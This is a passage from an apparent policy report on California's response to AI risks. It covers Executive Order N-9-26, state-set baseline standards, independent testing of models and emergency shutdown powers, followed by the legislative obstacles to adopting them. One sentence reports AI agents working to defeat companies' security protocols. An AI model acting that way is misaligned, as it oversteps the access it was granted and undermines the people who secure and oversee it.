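Later that month the Governor of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) cited AI agents that worked to defeat companies' security protocols and apparent attempts to make bioweapons with AI products. The order asked for recommendations, which the state published on 18 November. They propose that the state, "not companies themselves, should set baseline standards", according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Companies would also have to accept independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, and the state could order a dangerous model shut down in an emergency.

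Legislators would still have to pass these proposals. Moses notes that Californian bills usually take effect the following January, that a faster route generally needs a two-thirds vote or emergency powers, and that the federal government would probably oppose any binding requirement. Someone would also have to write the baseline. NIST has nothing finished that California could adopt, so state officials would have to choose between numbers like 95 and 99 themselves or find a committee to do it.
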